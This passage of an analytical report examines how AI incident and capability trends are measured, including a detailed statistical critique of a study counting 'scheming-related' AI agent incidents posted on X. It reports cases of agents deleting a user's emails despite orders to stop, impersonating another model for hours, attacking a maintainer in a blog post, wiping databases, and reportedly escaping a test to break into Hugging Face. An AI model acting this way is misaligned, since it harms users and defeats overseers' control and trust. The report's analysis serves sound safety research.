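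where t is the year and D is 0 up to 2011 and 1 from 2012. The term s absorbs the jump, so the growth rate b comes only from changes within each period. In this case attacks rose by 5% from 2010 to 2011 and by 41% from 2012 to 2013, when the total reached 12,036. Growth therefore seems to have sped up even without the jump, which a single b would hide, so each period needs its own slope.

However, s also absorbs any real change between 2011 and 2012. To separate that change from the effect of the new method, the team would have had to collect data for the same few months with both methods, as METR did when it ran the same models on two testing systems. A control series, which is a second count exposed to the same reporting change but not to the supposed cause, can sometimes help separate them.

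Marking a step requires only its date, so it is possible today for every AI series. NHTSA already keeps reports from before June 2025 in a separate archive. The CyberTipline's AI series needs marks where Amazon began large-scale scanning and where it tightened its matching in 2026.

### Correcting for late reports

Late reporting lowers AIID's newest totals, and it affects crash data too. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's driver-assistance system. Ford learned of one two weeks later from a social media post, and of the other a month later when federal investigators contacted it.

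An invented example shows how the epidemiologists' correction for delay works. Each row follows the incidents of one month as reports come in.

| Month of incident | Known after 1 month | After 2 months | After 3 months | Estimated final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 40 | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| February | 50 | 75 | | 100 |
| March | 60 | | | 120 |

The latest available counts fall from 80 for January to 75 for February and 60 for March because reports for the later months are still arriving. Between the first and second month after an incident, the known total for January and February together grew 1.5-fold, from 90 to 135. Between the second and third month, January's count grew 1.33-fold, from 60 to 80. Applying these growth rates gives estimates of 75 × 1.33 = 100 for February and 60 × 1.5 × 1.33 = 120 for March, so incidents were rising. The example assumes that no reports arrive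 after three months.

AIID's first count for 2025 was 362 incidents. If that total grows by 21%, as the 2023 total did after its first count, it will reach 362 × 1.21 = 438. This is plausible, since the total had already passed 390 by July 2026, but the 21% comes from a single year. Researchers could use AIID's regular database snapshots to measure reporting delays month by month, and separately for each type of harm, because chatbot cases surface later than scams.

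The correction assumes that delays follow a stable pattern. An editor's decision to search one country's old news, as happened with Kosovo, breaks that pattern, so analysts should leave out records found that way when measuring delays.

### Estimating what nobody recorded

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and checking how many fish in a second catch carry a mark. The same reasoning applies to two lists of incidents:

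N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of incidents on each list, m is the number on both, and N is the estimated total. Suppose the lists are two databases, one with 200 incidents and the other with 300, and 60 incidents are in both. The first database includes 60 of the second one's 300 incidents, or 20%. If it also includes 20% of all incidents, the total is 200 / 0.2 = 1,000. The two databases together contain 440 distinct incidents, so 560 would be in neither.

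The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Lists compiled from news reports break this assumption. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents, of which 200 are famous, and each list catches 80% of the famous ones and 5% of the rest. Each list then holds 200 incidents and they share about 130, so the formula gives an estimate of only 308.

Poor matching causes the opposite error. If researchers fail to match 12 of the 60 shared incidents in the first example because the two databases describe them differently, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,250.

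With three or more lists, analysts can allow for some of the dependence between the lists, but the estimate then relies on their model. Peru's truth commission had about 24,000 deaths on record from the country's internal conflict and used several lists to estimate a total of about 69,000. The economist Silvio Rendón later reanalysed the data and estimated about 48,000.

For AI, the estimate would be most useful if repeated every year, because m / n₂ estimates the share of incidents that the first list catches, and a change in that share distorts the trend. AIID and the OECD's monitor aren't yet suitable for this because they define incidents differently, both rely on the press, and nobody has published an event-by-event match of their records. Automated driving is a better place to start, since police reports and companies' crash reports come from largely separate sources, although researchers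 would need police forms to record whether the automated system was switched on.

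## Is the reported surge in AI "scheming" real?

Databases compiled from news reports miss most cases of AI agents defying their users, because an agent that deletes somebody's files and then lies about it rarely makes the news. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, searched for such cases on the social network X instead. Its report, *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), counted 65 incidents between 12 October and 12 November 2025 and 319 between 9 February and 12 March 2026, 4.9 times as many.

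The researchers define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what an AI system's developers or deployers intend. However, they count "scheming-related" incidents, a broader category that includes misalignment without concealment, concealment without misalignment, and other behaviour that could lead to scheming.

In one incident, an agent running on the open-source software OpenClaw deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. In another, an agent from the Chinese company Moonshot failed to start Claude Opus as requested and pretended to be Opus for seven hours. Only the second looks like scheming in the strict sense, but the study counts each as one incident. A claim that scheming rose fivefold therefore goes further than the study does, since it warns that scheming is hard to establish conclusively in any single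 case.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The researchers searched X for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting misconduct or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. They wanted transcripts so they could see what the AI did as well as what the user said it did. A cheap language model, instructed to keep doubtful posts, then discarded those that clearly had nothing to do with scheming.

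Claude Opus 4.6 read the remaining posts and scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9. A post scored 5 if a transcript or screenshot clearly showed misaligned or covert behaviour and an ordinary mistake was a less likely explanation, even if the evidence was partial or the behaviour minor. The researchers kept posts that scored 5 or more and merged those about the same event.

| | Whole period | First month | Last month | Growth |
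|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 | | | |
| Posts left after screening | 183,420 | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Posts scoring 5 or more | 895 | | | |
| Separate incidents | 698 | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Negative posts about AI | | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

Merging matters because 112 of the 895 posts were about a single incident, the OpenClaw email deletion. Software first grouped posts with similar wording, then combined groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. The last step was a review of every group of three or more posts. The study calls this review manual but lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for it.

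The review made at least one questionable decision when it counted five posts about the coding tool Replit as five separate incidents. By the study's own description, two of the posts report the same database deletion, two concern the same wiped codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of several agents' destructive actions. The database deletion also appears to be one that Fortune covered in July 2025, three months before the study period began. The study dates incidents by when people post about them, so an old event can count as a new one.

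Other merging errors probably hide growth. The more often agents from one company delete data, the more likely the software is to combine separate cases into one. For example, it merged six users' unrelated reports of Claude deleting data, which the review later separated.

### Did the count rise throughout the period?

Incidents rose from an average of 2.0 a day in the first month to 10.0 in the last. The researchers compared the two months with a Mann-Whitney test, which pairs every day in one month with every day in the other. The later day had more incidents in about 1,017 of the 1,024 pairs, counting ties as half. If the days are independent, the probability of a gap this large arising by chance is about 5 in a trillion. Welch's t-test, which compares the averages, gave a similar result.

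Both tests leave out the 88 days between the first and last months, which had 314 incidents, or 3.6 a day. The daily rate rose about 1.8-fold from the first month to this middle period and 2.8-fold from there to the last month.

The study's appendix also fits a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, to all 152 days, assuming growth at a constant percentage rate. The estimated rate was 47% a month, which compounds to 4.8-fold over the 120 days between the midpoints of the first and last months, so the headline figure doesn't result from leaving out the days in between. But constant growth from the first month's level would have produced about four and a half incidents a day in the middle period, more than the actual 3.6. Much of the rise therefore came late, and plotting the estimated growth rate against the start date would show how late.

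### What the comparison series rule out

A count of posts can rise simply because people talk more about AI. To check this, the researchers used the two other series in the table as controls. Incidents grew 2.9 times as much as posts about scheming and 3.5 times as much as negative posts about AI. Adding both controls to the regression lowered the growth rate of incidents from about 47% a month to about 27%. Over the same 120 days, that is 2.6-fold growth instead of 4.8-fold, so general talk explains a large part of the rise but not all.

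The remaining growth is also less certain statistically. The regression first gave it a p-value below one in a billion, but daily counts were more scattered than a Poisson model allows. A refit that permits extra scatter gave 0.006. Both versions treat each day as independent, although one news story or product launch can affect posting for a week or more. If each day's count, after removing the trend, has a correlation of ρ with the next day's and this fades steadily, the standard error should be larger by a factor of

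√((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ))

If the correlation ρ is 0.3, the p-value rises from 0.006 to about 0.04, and if ρ is 0.5, it rises to about 0.11. The study doesn't report ρ. The 4.9-fold rise in the raw count would easily remain statistically significant after either correction.

Even a statistically robust result would leave several explanations open, because the control series measure general interest in AI but not the habits of people who run agents.

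- **More agents in use.** The study lists nine launches between November 2025 and March 2026, including OpenClaw, two versions of OpenAI's Codex, and Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. If people ran agents for three times as many hours in March as in October, this growth in exposure could explain the remaining rise with no change in how agents behave.
- **More powerful tools.** A chatbot can't wipe a hard drive, but an agent with access to the user's computer can. Harm may rise because agents have more opportunities to cause it, even if models are no more inclined to deceive.
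- **Changes in what people post.** Merging removes the 111 extra posts about the deleted emails, but not the posts of users whom that story prompted to share their own. Coding agents also display each command as they run it, so a screenshot of one is often better evidence than a screenshot of a chat.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that wider use, changes in reporting, more capable models and a greater tendency to scheme could all help explain the rise. They could use their existing data to help distinguish between these explanations, because their scoring model also flags posts that show ordinary mistakes, such as an agent misunderstanding an instruction. Reports of these mistakes should increase with wider use and more posting, but not with a greater tendency to scheme. If scheming-related incidents grew much faster than ordinary mistakes, the case for a change in behaviour would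 be considerably stronger. The comparison would still be imperfect, because better models may make fewer honest mistakes.

### How much depends on the cut-off score?

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the minimum to be counted. Another 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. In the highest-scoring incident, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking him.

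The researchers told the scoring model that scores of 7 to 9 are the ones that should reliably indicate trends. Only 30 incidents scored that high, and the study doesn't break scores down by month. If those 30 were spread over time like the rest, there were about three in the first month and 14 in the last. With numbers that small, the true growth could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 16-fold. Including incidents that scored 6 would give 182, enough for a rough trend.

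Raising the cut-off from 5 to 6 divides the count by 3.8. If the number of posts changes as steeply just below 5, a general rise in scores of about 0.8 points would multiply the count by 2.9, which is all the growth that remains after allowing for the increase in posts about scheming. On the researchers' scale, the main difference between a 4 and a 5 is whether the evidence is incomplete or clear, so slightly better screenshots could have a large effect, though there is no direct evidence that they did.

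A stricter cut-off alone wouldn't settle this, because better screenshots would raise high scores too. Comparing posts with the same kind of evidence would help more. The scoring model records whether each post contains a transcript, a shared chat link or only a description, so the researchers could recalculate the trend for each type.

The researchers did test how well the model scores posts. Two experts independently scored 52 posts and reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.70, well above the 0.31 that MIT's reviewers reached when rating the severity of incidents. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 against the experts' consensus, the best of nine models. As in MIT's test, the model had an easier task than the experts, because it only had to match a settled answer. The researchers chose the 52 posts to include some with scheming-related behaviour and some without, and good agreement on that mixture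 doesn't show that the model can tell a 4 from a 5.

A test on 52 posts also can't measure rare mistakes. Only about one screened post in 200 scored 5 or more, so if the model wrongly gave such a score to one post in 1,000, about 180 of the 895 would be false alarms. But a steady error rate would make growth look smaller, because false alarms would rise only 1.7-fold, as the number of posts did. The error rate would have to rise to exaggerate the trend.

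### What happened after March

The Centre has continued the count through its Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK's AI Security Institute funds. *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), from the technology news site IT之家, reports that the Observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up 94% from 158 in June. In the 30 days to 7 August it recorded 338, or 11.3 a day, above an earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March.

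The size of the July increase depends on the starting point.

| July 2026 compared with | Incidents a day then | Incidents a day in July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month of the study | 2.0 | 9.9 | 4.9-fold |
| Middle of the study | 3.6 | 9.9 | 2.8-fold |
| Last month of the study | 10.0 | 9.9 | None |
| June 2026 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 1.9-fold |

These comparisons assume that the Observatory still uses the study's search terms, scoring model and cut-off. IT之家 doesn't say whether it does, and describes the cases as loss-of-control or AI safety incidents, not scheming-related ones. The March peak of 10.5 a day is close to the study's average of 10.0 for its last month, which suggests that the two series match at least at that point.

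If they match, the trend fitted to the study didn't last. Growth of 47% a month from the study's last month would have produced about 60 incidents a day by mid-July, six times the number recorded. June's count was about half the late-winter level. IT之家 also gives a total of 1,664 incidents by 9 August. If that total starts in October 2025, the Observatory recorded only about five a day between mid-March and the end of May. According to the headline, the whole total is from 2026, which would make the spring figure higher.

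The series therefore looks more like two bursts than steady exponential growth, and both bursts came in periods with prominent news about agents. The first period included the story of the deleted emails. In July, according to *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026), OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes several such incidents, reported by companies and the UK's AI Security Institute, that surfaced within a few weeks. Such news could prompt users to look harder for misbehaviour and post what they find, but stronger agents could also have caused both the news and the posts. July's figures for the two control series would help separate these explanations,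 but IT之家's report doesn't include them.

The fall from March to June is as hard to interpret as the rises before and after it. Each hour of use may have become safer, especially if people were running more agents by then. Users may also have stopped posting about behaviour that no longer surprised them.

### A warning signal, not a rate

Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that the count can be useful even if it is imprecise. They compare it to near-miss reports in aviation, which can expose a weakness before a crash, and to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Nobody can verify every such report, but an unusual cluster is a reason to investigate.

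The main advantage of posts is speed, since one can appear within minutes of an incident, whereas the EU's rules allow companies two to 15 days to report a serious one. The researchers also found that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of their cases. The posts show that some behaviours previously seen mainly in laboratory tests, such as deceiving users to complete a task, also occur in ordinary use.

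This is a good argument for using the count as an alarm. A false alarm takes up some of investigators' time, and the near-doubling in July deserved a closer look whatever caused it. But the argument doesn't support using the count as evidence that models are becoming more deceptive. The researchers say that would require knowing in how many interactions a model could have schemed but didn't, which posts on X can't show.

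Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes Axios reporting in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Like the Observatory's total, this is a count, not a rate, but developers have the records to calculate a rate. Each month they could check a random sample of agent sessions with the same classifier and cut-off, and publish the share of sessions with scheming-related behaviour for each model. Following one model over several months would show the effect of changes in how people use it. Comparing old and new models on similar tasks in the same month would show whether the newer ones behave worse.

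If one session in 10,000 contained such behaviour, developers would need to sample about 230,000 sessions a month to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. They would also have to keep enough old transcripts to rescore whenever they changed the classifier, so that they didn't mistake better detection for an increase in the behaviour.

Successful concealment is harder to deal with. Users can post only about deception they notice, so if models became better at hiding it, the count on X could fall while scheming increased. Developers have a similar problem. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI can do. Developers can measure part of this gap if they plant known cases of hidden misconduct among the sampled sessions and publish how many the classifier finds.

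## Which checks should a trend pass before it is used as evidence?

The same few faults recur in trends in benchmark scores, incident records and online posts. A short standard list of checks can catch most of them, usually with data the publisher already has.

| Check | Fault it catches | How to run it | The trend fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the window and the measure in advance | A start date chosen because the trend looks steep from there | Write both down before seeing the results, or test the trend on data that arrived later | It appears only in the data that suggested it |
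| Vary the start and end dates | A result that depends on one unusual year or model | Refit from every plausible start and end date and plot the slopes | The direction changes, or the published rate is at the edge of the range |
| Drop each point and each source in turn | One model, company or contributor producing the whole trend | Refit without each one | One removal changes the conclusion |
| Fit rival curves and score them on later data | A shape read into random variation | Fit several curves to the early data and compare their errors on the rest | The claimed curve forecasts no better than a simpler one |
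| Correct break tests for the search | A bend found by trying many dates | Search for breaks in simulated series that have none | The simulated series often bend as sharply |
| Hold the test, sources and rules fixed, or link them | A change in tasks, intake or definitions | Use one version throughout, or run the old and new versions side by side for a while | The method changed inside the window and nobody measured the effect |
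| Show a control series and a denominator | Growth in attention or use | Plot a series exposed to the same reporting changes, and divide by exposure | The control rises as fast, or a claim about risk rests on a count alone |
| Publish the data edition and every change of method | Figures that nobody can reproduce | Name the download date, keep the file, and list the changes with their dates | An outsider can't recompute the figure |

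Failing a check usually narrows a claim without refuting it. NCMEC's count of AI-related reports grew 22-fold in 2025 with Amazon's reports included. Without them, it grew between fivefold and elevenfold, which is still a steep rise.

In an incident database, the sources to drop are contributors, news outlets and types of harm. In a capability series, they are benchmarks, groups of similar tasks, and developers. When the data are daily, analysts should remove whole blocks of neighbouring days, as Epoch AI did, because the days on either side of a single missing day contain almost the same information.

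A short program can correct for the search for a break date. The analyst fits a straight line to the data and generates 1,000 artificial series with the same dates, steady growth and amount of random scatter, but no real break. The analyst then runs the same search for the best break date on each series and records how much the bend improves the fit. If the improvement is at least as large as in the real data for 200 of the 1,000 series, the corrected p-value is 0.2 and the claim of a break fails this check.

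### Running every defensible analysis

A trend may change little when an analyst varies one choice at a time, even if the published combination of choices gives the most striking result. Short et al. (2026) note that researchers' choices in collecting, processing and analysing data are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical basis. One remedy is to run every defensible combination and publish all the results.

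Steegen et al. (2016) call this a multiverse analysis. They applied it to a psychology study that had found that single women were less religious at the fertile stage of their cycle, while women in relationships were more religious (p = 0.012). Before testing anything, the original researchers had to make decisions such as which days counted as fertile and whether a woman who was dating one person counted as single. Steegen et al. listed reasonable options for five such decisions, which gave 180 combinations, and discarded 60 that were inconsistent. Only 7 of the remaining 120 combinations gave a significant result.

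A specification curve extends the idea to every decision in the analysis, including the statistical model. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, set out three steps:

1. List every specification (a complete set of analysis choices) that fits the theory, is statistically valid and doesn't merely duplicate another.
2. Run them all, sort the estimates from lowest to highest, and mark under each one the choices that produced it.
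3. Test whether the results as a whole could have come from data with no effect.

They applied specification curve analysis to a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Five decisions, such as which extreme storms to exclude, produced 1,728 specifications. The estimated effect ranged from one fewer death to 12 more. Most estimates had the predicted sign, but only 37 were statistically significant. For the third step, they could shuffle the names among the hurricanes, rerun all 1,728 specifications and repeat this many times to show what the curve looks like when names have no effect. According to FORRT's *Specification Curve Analysis*, the method differs from a multiverse analysis in this use of statistical inference and in the type of chart.

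METR's published doubling times form a small specification curve, with three start dates and two task suites giving six results between 88.6 and 196.5 days. Changing the suite moves the result by at most 35 days, while changing the start date moves it by up to 108, so readers should question the start date first. Adding three more choices would give 48 specifications: all tasks or only the private ones, a separate slope for each model or a shared one, and every tested model or only the record-holders. For a joint test of whether growth sped up, simulated histories with steady growth are a better comparison than shuffled release dates, because shuffling would remove the growth as well as any speed-up.

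Simonsohn and colleagues accept that researchers will still disagree about which specifications are valid. Counting how many specifications support a claim is a weak test, because somebody can add poor analyses that all point the same way. A specification curve also covers only choices made after data collection. All 48 METR specifications would draw on METR's one pool of tasks, and for most of the longest tasks they would rely on METR's own estimates of how long people need.

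### How large would the reporting change have to be?

A tipping-point calculation shows how much reporting would have to change to produce the whole rise in incidents. This makes the common dispute over whether a rise is just due to reporting more concrete. Medical statisticians use the same idea when patients drop out of a trial, calculating how badly those patients would have to have fared to overturn the result.

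For recorded incidents, the calculation starts from the ratio of the two counts:

362 / 233 = 1.55

If the number of real incidents didn't change, the share recorded in the database must have risen by 55%, for example from 20% to 31%. A smaller increase in that share would explain part of the rise in recorded incidents.

| Increase in the share recorded | Rise in real incidents that remains |
|---|---|
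| None | 55% |
| 10% | 41% |
| 20% | 29% |
| 40% | 11% |
| 55% | None |

The next check is whether a change of that size is plausible. The whole rise is 129 incidents a year, or about 11 a month. AIID's editors added 109 records in one quarter of 2026 and 148 in the next, an increase of 13 a month, and Atherton attributes some of that batch to working through older reporting. So the editors' output can change by enough to produce the whole rise in the annual count. This doesn't show that it did in 2025, but reporting and record-keeping remain serious explanations.

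The same calculation gives a very different answer for METR's time horizons. Between GPT-4o in May 2024 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, horizons doubled about six times, compared with just under three at the doubling time METR fitted since 2019. Measurement error could explain all the extra growth only if METR had overstated Opus 4.5's horizon about ninefold relative to GPT-4o's. METR's uncertainty about individual task lengths is roughly a factor of three or four, and errors on many tasks partly cancel. Measurement error probably accounts for some of the speed-up but is unlikely to account for all of it.

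A tipping point is only as reliable as the judgement about what is plausible. It also covers only one explanation at a time, but several moderate changes can together explain a trend that none could explain alone, because their effects multiply.

### Checking one claim: "recorded AI incidents rose 55% from 2024 to 2025"

The AI Index publishes totals from the AI Incident Database (AIID) every year, so nobody picked 2025 for its steep rise. Stanford HAI says it continues to rely on AIID because its records are reliable and stable. The claim passes the window and measure checks, although two totals can't show whether growth is speeding up.

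**Start and end dates.** The upward direction of the incident trend clearly holds when the start or end date changes. Booth (2026) reports that incidents in the first ten months of 2025 passed the total for 2024, so the rise doesn't depend on November and December. Growth is also steep whether measured from 2022 or 2023.

One check is whether a single contributor, outlet or type of harm accounts for the whole rise in incidents. It would have to supply 129 more incidents in 2025 than in 2024, over a third of the 2025 total. That is unlikely for a single contributor but possible for a broad type of harm. MIT AI Risk Repository data attribute about half of reported incidents to systems that generate images, voices or video. If, hypothetically, that share rose from 45% in 2024 to 55% in 2025, such incidents grew by 90% and all others by 27%. The real calculation needs yearly figures.

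The AI Incident Database (AIID) already has most of what this check requires. It has a leaderboard of its top contributors and news sites, and a calendar of submissions by year and contributor. The check is worth running because voluntary reporting gives the database some sampling bias, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository. That bias distorts the growth rate only if it changed between the two years.

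**Alternative growth curves.** A forecaster in early 2025 could have predicted that year's incident count by assuming incidents would grow by the same percentage as in 2024, or by the same number. Which method was more accurate depends on which total for 2023 the forecaster used.

| Total used for 2023 | Forecast from the same percentage growth | Forecast from the same number added | First count for 2025 |
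|---|---|---|---|
| 123 (first count) | 441 | 343 | 362 |
| 149 (updated count) | 364 | 317 | 362 |

Adding the same number of incidents gives the better forecast with the first count, but the percentage forecast misses by only two incidents with the updated count. The check therefore can't support a claim that incidents are growing exponentially. This doesn't affect the 55% claim, which doesn't depend on a particular curve.

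**Break tests.** The claim doesn't say that growth changed at a particular date, so there is no search to correct for.

The claim fails the check for **fixed rules and sources**. For most of 2024, the editors divided their time between old and new cases. Atherton reports that around November they had worked through much of their initial backlog and could then keep up more easily with new incidents. Faster processing would raise the first count for 2025 relative to 2024 even if incidents had not become more common.

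The record numbers put a rough limit on this effect. Editors created 58 records in December 2024 and January 2025. Of these, 38 concern events in 2024, 13 concern events in January 2025, and seven concern earlier years, including one from 2017. The last was number 913. Atherton's roundup for the following winter ends at number 1361, so editors added 448 records in the year between.

If the AI Index counted each year's incidents at the end of the following January, the 362 incidents for 2025 would include the 13 already recorded and 349 of the 448 new ones. The remaining 99 would be from other years. Even if all 99 were from 2024, that year's total would be 332, and 2025's would still be 9% higher. This is an extreme case, because some of the 99 must be from January 2026 or from before 2024.

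The next table gives more realistic comparisons, assuming that the 2024 total grew in its first year by either 26 incidents or 21%. These figures are the 2023 total's growth as a count and as a percentage. The July 2026 rows add the dozen events from 2024 that editors recorded between February and July 2026.

| Comparison | 2024 | 2025 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First count of each year | 233 | 362 | 55% |
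| Both as of July 2026, 2024 up by 26 | 271 | 399 | 47% |
| Both as of January 2026, 2024 up by 26 | 259 | 362 | 40% |
| Both as of July 2026, 2024 up by 21% | 294 | 399 | 36% |
| Both as of January 2026, 2024 up by 21% | 282 | 362 | 28% |

Every comparison shows a rise, and the published figure is the highest of the five. Late entries make the same-day comparisons understate growth, while the backlog probably makes the comparison of first counts overstate it. The like-for-like rise is therefore probably between 28% and 55%.

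**Control series and denominator.** The claim is about recorded incidents, so it needs neither check. A claim about danger would need both, and the available figures don't support one. According to the OECD (2025), incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, the proportion of surveyed organisations reporting an incident stayed at 8%, and the number of ChatGPT users grew faster than the number of incidents.

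**Data edition.** Stanford HAI warns in a footnote that totals for past years keep changing, but gives the chart's source only as AIID, 2025. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) documents the same figures better. Its data file includes a version date of 20 April 2026 and the publication date of the AI Index the data came from. Neither source names the AIID snapshot behind the numbers, although Paeth and colleagues point out that anyone can download one. AIID tells users not to treat it as a static data product. The claim partly passes this check, and naming the snapshot would let it pass fully.

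The sentence that survives is longer than the original:

In its first count for each year, the AI Index found 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. An unknown part of that rise comes from editors recording new cases faster.

A newspaper would want something shorter. "Recorded AI incidents rose again in 2025, probably by between a quarter and a half" is also accurate.

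### Do the checks delay warnings?

A trend that reflects a real danger can fail these checks, because most AI series have only a dozen or so useful points, and tests on so few points often miss real changes.

Suppose time horizons double every six months, then start doubling every four. Testers measure one new leading model each quarter, and results typically fall about half a doubling above or below the trend. With six models before the change and six after, a standard test at the 5% level detects the speed-up only about a quarter of the time, even if the analyst knows when it happened. Detection is harder if the analyst also has to estimate the date. With twelve models after the change, the chance of detection is only a little over half. By then, three years after the change, time horizons are eight times as long as the old trend predicted.

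The more checks a trend must pass, the more likely a sound trend is to fail one by mistake. If eight independent checks each wrongly fail a sound trend 5% of the time, about a third of sound trends will fail at least one.

A negative result from a weak test is therefore little evidence against a speed-up. Someone who thinks a speed-up is as likely as not, and tests for it with six models on each side, should raise the probability from 50% to about 84% if the result is significant, but lower it only to about 44% if it isn't. A finding of "no significant acceleration" is then almost no evidence of steady growth, and it should be reported with the test's power.

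In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, because companies choose what to disclose and some harms are much harder to measure than others. They add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They are responding to two positions from 2024. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said when he vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. An article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that policies which commit governments heavily should require strong evidence of the risk.

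A count of past harm can't show the risk of events that haven't happened yet. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 28% per launch. Before the explosion, a chart of shuttle disasters would have shown none and still passed every check on the list.

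Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rules. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, and they accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone these. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by making them register large models, assess risks or report incidents. Weak evidence is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce the missing information.

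This is persuasive for incident reporting, because we can settle hardly any of the open questions about AI harm without better records. The two camps also disagree less than their slogans suggest. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that Bommasani and his co-authors also called for incident reporting and monitoring, but say that Bommasani's group gave regulators no particular role in it.

Casper and colleagues are less convincing when they call the downside of process rules practically negligible. They are discussing model registration, where a badly placed threshold means some extra paperwork. Reporting duties can be a heavier burden. Amazon's scanning produced more than a million reports to NCMEC, which had to be processed, and Amazon later withdrew 99.6% of them. New duties also cause jumps in the counts that policymakers use, so a law passed because incidents are rising will make recorded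 incidents rise further.

### Matching the checks to the decision

How strict the checks should be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let F be the cost of acting on a trend that isn't real, M the cost of ignoring one that is, and p the probability that the trend is real. Acting is better when the expected cost of ignoring the trend is higher than the expected cost of a false alarm:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M)

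The costs in this table are invented and show only how the threshold moves.

| Decision | Cost if the trend is false (F) | Cost of ignoring a real trend (M) | Act if p is above | Checks to require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate a cluster of reports | 1 | 50 | 2% | State the window and the data edition |
| Make companies report incidents | 5 | 50 | 9% | Also vary the dates and drop the largest source |
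| Double a fraud unit's budget | 20 | 40 | 33% | Also check for changes in the rules and show a control series |
| Ban a use of AI | 100 | 100 | 50% | All eight |
| Remove a safeguard because harm seems to be falling | 300 | 100 | 75% | All eight, with the power of each test |

The speed-up that failed its test had a probability of 44%. If these were the costs, that would still justify the first three decisions, but not a ban. The Loss of Control Observatory's count of incidents on X is good enough evidence for the decision in the first row and perhaps the second, which is roughly what its creators claim.

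The last row matters because people tend to apply strict checks only to alarming trends. Surfshark suggested that developers had begun to prevent incidents in 2023, but late entries roughly halved the decline behind that suggestion. A regulator who relaxed a rule because of it would have made a worse mistake than one who opened an unnecessary investigation.

The harm from acting on a false trend and the harm from ignoring a real one are both uncertain, and each side in a policy dispute has reasons to exaggerate one of them. Setting the thresholds for action before the data arrive makes this exaggeration harder. For example, a regulator could announce that it will open an inquiry if severe incidents double under a fixed definition, and consider restrictions only if the rise also still appears when compared with a control series and when the largest source is removed. Decisions that are easy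 to reverse can have lower thresholds, provided someone sets a date to review them against the next edition of the data.
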